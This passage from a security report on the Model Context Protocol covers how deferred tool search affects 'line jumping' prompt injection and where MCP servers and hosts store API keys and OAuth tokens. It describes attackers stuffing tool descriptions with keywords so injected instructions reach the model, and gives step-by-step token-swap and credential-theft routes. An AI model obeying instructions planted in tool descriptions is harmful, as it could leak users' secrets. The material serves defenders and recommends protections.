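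Another change keeps most tool descriptions out of the context at first. Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* explains that the model starts with only a summary of the available tools. When it needs a tool, it searches the catalogue, which adds up to five matching definitions to the context by default. They stay there until the software condenses that part of the conversation.

Anthropic built tool search to save context and help the model choose the right tool. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that a typical setup with five services, including GitHub and Slack, uses about 55,000 tokens for tool definitions alone, and that tool search usually cuts this by more than 85%. The model also gets markedly worse at choosing tools once more than 30 to 50 are available. Neither page presents the feature as a defence against malicious servers.

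Loading tool descriptions only when a search finds them weakens line jumping as Trail of Bits first described it. If a user connects a server with the shell prefix instruction in a tool description, the full text no longer reaches the model automatically. But the search matches the user's task against names and descriptions that the server's developer wrote, so an attacker can fill a description with common keywords to make it turn up often. Once the description is in the context, line jumping works as before.

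Some text still loads at the start. Claude Code always loads its core built-in tools, such as those for reading and editing files, and any MCP tools that the user has exempted from tool search. With an optional setting, it also loads all other definitions at the start if they would take up less than 10% of the context window, so none are deferred for a user with only a few servers. Tool search is also unavailable with some older models and on some cloud platforms.

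Server instructions need particular attention. Tool search delays loading tool definitions, but Anthropic does not list server instructions among the text that is deferred, so a reviewer should assume that the model receives them from the start. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic doubled the default length limit for server instructions to 4,096 characters, which is about five times the length of the roughly 800-character description in Trail of Bits' white-text example.

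## Checking where API keys and tokens are stored

A server that reads a company's GitLab projects or looks up addresses on Google Maps has to identify itself to that service, usually with an API key or an OAuth token. Anyone who steals a copy of either can use it as easily as the owner can.

The user creates an API key on the service's website, and it usually works until someone revokes it, often with access to the whole account. With OAuth, the user signs in through a browser and approves certain permissions, called scopes, such as reading files but not changing them. The service then issues an access token that covers only those scopes and usually expires soon. It may also issue a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens and needs as much protection as an API key.

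Stolen keys can stay useful for years. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), more than 64% of the leaked credentials the company confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

The unencrypted key files described in Trail of Bits' fourth post are an ordinary case of insecure storage. An attacker can steal the keys without prompt injection, just by reading a file through malware, a flaw in unrelated software, another account on the same computer or a badly protected cloud backup. The wrapper mcp-context-protector does not protect these files.

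### Keys in configuration files

The official MCP servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables. The host application often fills these in from a configuration file where the user has pasted the key. Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS, `claude_desktop_config.json`, had world-readable permissions (`-rw-r--r--`).

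In `-rw-r--r--`, the characters after the first dash form three groups, which give the permissions for the owner, the owner's group and everyone else. Read counts as 4, write as 2 and execute as 1, so `rw-` is 6, `r--` is 4 and the whole mode is 0644. Trail of Bits concluded that any process or user on the system could read the file.

That conclusion is probably too broad as it applies to other users of the same Mac. The file is inside the user's Library folder, which macOS normally creates with mode 0700. Only the owner can enter a folder with that mode, so other ordinary accounts can't reach the file, whatever its own permissions. Trail of Bits printed the permissions of the file but not those of the folders above it. Users can check theirs with `ls -ld ~/Library`, which should show `drwx------`. The folder's permissions don't protect copies of the file stored elsewhere, and they don't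 stop programs that run under the user's own account.

Even if the configuration file is private, a key passed as a command-line argument can also leak, because on most Linux systems other users can see the arguments of running programs in the process list. GitGuardian found popular setup guides that pass a Figma key this way.

### Keys typed into a chat

Some users type a key into the conversation and rely on the model to pass it to the server. Superargs, a wrapper from the developer Supercorp, was built for this. A malicious server can then steal the key along with the conversation history, and the host application may also save the key in a log. Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs with mode 0644 (world-readable). Cursor's logs were in a hidden folder directly under the home directory, outside Library, so whether other users could read them depended on the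 permissions of the hidden folder and the home directory.

A community-made server for the design tool Figma had both problems. The user could set the API token through a tool call, which put it in the conversation. The server then saved the token to a file in the home directory with the Node.js function `fs.writeFileSync`. By default, this function requests mode 0666, which lets everyone read and write the file.

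The operating system then removes the permissions listed in the user's umask setting. The common umask 022 removes write permission from the group and everyone else, so 0666 becomes 0644. Other users who can reach the file can then read the token but not replace it. With a umask of 000, the file would stay at 0666 and they could do both.

If attackers can write to the file, they don't need the victim's token:

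1. The attacker opens a Figma account and creates a token for it.
2. The attacker replaces the victim's token in the file with this one.
3. The server reads the file and connects to the attacker's account.
4. Whatever the victim saves through the server goes to the attacker.

Trail of Bits compared this to session fixation, an attack in which the victim unknowingly uses an account the attacker controls. If the account were at a bank or cryptocurrency exchange, the victim could be tricked into depositing money into it. The firm did not report trying the attack. Under umask 022, the attack would generally require a program running as the victim, and a victim might notice that their existing designs had disappeared.

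### What a keychain adds

Changing a file's mode to 0600 lets only its owner read and write it. But the operating system checks which account a program runs under, so malware that the user has started can read the file as easily as Claude Desktop can.

Cyata's *Whispering Secrets Loudly* (2025), published ten days before the Trail of Bits post, reported that Claude Desktop ran local servers with the user's full permissions. A malicious server could therefore read the configuration file as soon as it started, before any approval dialog appeared, and send out the keys of all the other servers. The application code that Cyata published gives each server only the environment variables from its own entry in that file, but this offers little protection if the server can open the whole file. Anthropic marked Cyata's report as a duplicate, which suggests that it already knew about the problem.

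Attackers search personal files for credentials. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack of November 2025, malicious npm packages collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so securing one copy would have left the others exposed. The attack was not specific to MCP, and 59% of the machines were automated build systems, not personal computers.

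A keychain is an encrypted store that the operating system manages. A program saves a key there under a name and requests it when needed. macOS can require the user's consent before giving the key to an application other than the one that saved it. Windows and Linux usually offer less protection against malware, because another program running as the same user can often retrieve the key while the user is logged in.

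On all three systems, a keychain keeps the readable key out of configuration files and their backups. Grafana's *Keychain credential storage* describes a command-line tool whose configuration file contains only a reference to the stored credential. The reference is tied to the file's location, so someone who copies the file can't use the reference. But a keychain can't protect a key from the server that legitimately receives it.

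### How common insecure storage is

Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro examined the code and documentation of 19,402 MCP servers for *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*. They found that 9,294 (48%) recommended passing secrets through a `.env` file, which stores environment variables in plain text. This figure measures what developers recommend, not how many keys attackers could read. The other 52% were not necessarily safe, since Oliveira and Fiser described the usual alternative as writing the key into a configuration file.

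In 2025, GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages. When it tested them, 2,117 (8.8%) worked. These secrets were a small part of the 28.65 million new ones it found on public GitHub that year, but those that worked were available to anyone. File permissions could not protect them, because the owners had published the files themselves. GitGuardian partly blamed official setup guides that show keys written directly into the configuration.

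Moving servers to a hosting company takes the keys off the user's computer but collects many customers' keys in one place. Smithery is a popular registry that also hosts servers. GitGuardian found a flaw in it that gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and the keys of thousands of customers.

### OAuth in MCP

The MCP maintainers have changed the authorization rules in every version since the first. The main steps, most of them listed by Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, were:

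| Version | Authorization rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; developers chose their own method |
| March 2025 | Optional framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain one meant for another service |
| November 2025 | Clients can request further scopes as they need them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the stated issuer of a login response and must not reuse their credentials with another issuer |

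These rules make stolen tokens less useful and logins harder to redirect, but apply only to servers reached over HTTP. For local servers that communicate through standard input and output, Model Context Protocol (2025) advised developers in March 2025 not to follow the authorization framework and to take credentials "from the environment" instead. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) repeats this advice and keeps authorization optional. The advice covers how a key reaches the server, not where the host application keeps it, so a host can follow it and still store the key in a plaintext file.

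A remote server can also use OAuth with its clients and still hold a long-lived key for the service behind it. In November 2025 the maintainers added a safer way for a server to ask for such a key. The protocol requires servers to send the user to a web page to enter passwords, API keys and access tokens, and forbids asking for them in a form inside the host application. The secret then reaches the server without passing through the client or the chat. The rule covers only these requests, so it would not by itself stop a tool from accepting a key as a parameter, as the Figma server's did.

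The host application must also support the browser method. Claude Code has done so since version 2.1.76, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. Vercel, a hosting company, noted that in practice a developer's choice between a form and a web page depends on client support.

Another change may put more secrets into conversations. Since July 2026, a server that needs to remember something between calls gives the model a handle, a string that the model passes back as a tool argument. Kale (2026) warned in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can read a handle may be able to use it as a credential. A server can prevent this by checking on every request that the handle belongs to the user making the request.

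### Claude Code and Claude Desktop

On macOS, Claude Code stores the user's own login credentials in the Keychain. If it can't write to the Keychain, for example because the Keychain is locked during a remote session, it stores them in a file with mode 0600, as it always does on Linux. On Windows, according to Anthropic, the file relies on the access controls of the user's profile folder.

Anthropic says only that OAuth tokens for MCP servers are "stored securely". SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that version 2.1.257 on Linux stored these tokens unencrypted in the same 0600 file. The file's permissions protect the tokens from other users but not from malware running as the owner. SecretSpec makes software for storing secrets and recommended its own product as the remedy, but anyone with a Linux machine can repeat the check. SecretSpec also noted that Codex,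 OpenAI's coding assistant, lets users choose the system keyring for their MCP tokens.

Claude Code saves MCP server entries, including any API keys typed into them, in `~/.claude.json` or in a project file called `.mcp.json` that teams are meant to share. Instead of the key, users can enter a reference such as `${API_KEY}`, which Claude Code replaces with the value of an environment variable when it loads the entry. This keeps the key out of a shared file, though the user still has to store the value somewhere.

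Oliveira and Fiser found no way to refer to a keychain entry in Claude Desktop's configuration file. Instead, they wrote a script that fetches the key from the keychain and then starts the server, and put the script's name in the configuration file. Developers of packaged desktop extensions, which Anthropic introduced in June 2025, can mark a setting as sensitive so that Claude Desktop keeps it in the operating system's credential store. Users who add a local server by editing the configuration file should still assume that any key in it is readable.

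Remote servers don't use that file. Anthropic lets each user sign in with OAuth, or the owner of an organisation's account can enter one key for everybody, though this second option is still in beta. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), administrators can also approve a server once and give employees access through the company's login system, so employees don't have to handle keys.

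### Checks for users, developers and service providers

Trail of Bits recommended using only servers that support OAuth or use the operating system's credential store. A user can check for either before connecting a server. If a key is unavoidable, its permissions should be as narrow as possible. Anthropic's examples use a GitHub token limited to chosen repositories and a read-only database account.

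After setup, the user can search the configuration files and chat logs for the first few characters of the key. If a file contains the key, running `chmod 600` on it prevents other accounts from reading it, though Trail of Bits considered this a last resort. A key that has appeared in a chat or a public repository needs to be revoked and replaced, because deleting the text doesn't affect copies. Removing a remote server from Claude Code deletes its OAuth tokens from the computer but doesn't revoke them, so the user should first run `claude mcp logout` with the server's name.

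Server developers can save keys through the credential functions of Windows and macOS, which encrypt them automatically. Developers who have to use a file should create it with mode 0600 rather than rely on the user's umask. The server should ask for keys through a web page, never through a tool parameter, and its setup guide should not show a key written into the configuration.

Companies whose services these servers connect to can make long-lived keys unnecessary by offering OAuth with short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. Those that still issue API keys can give them expiry dates and let customers restrict each key to particular data and actions.
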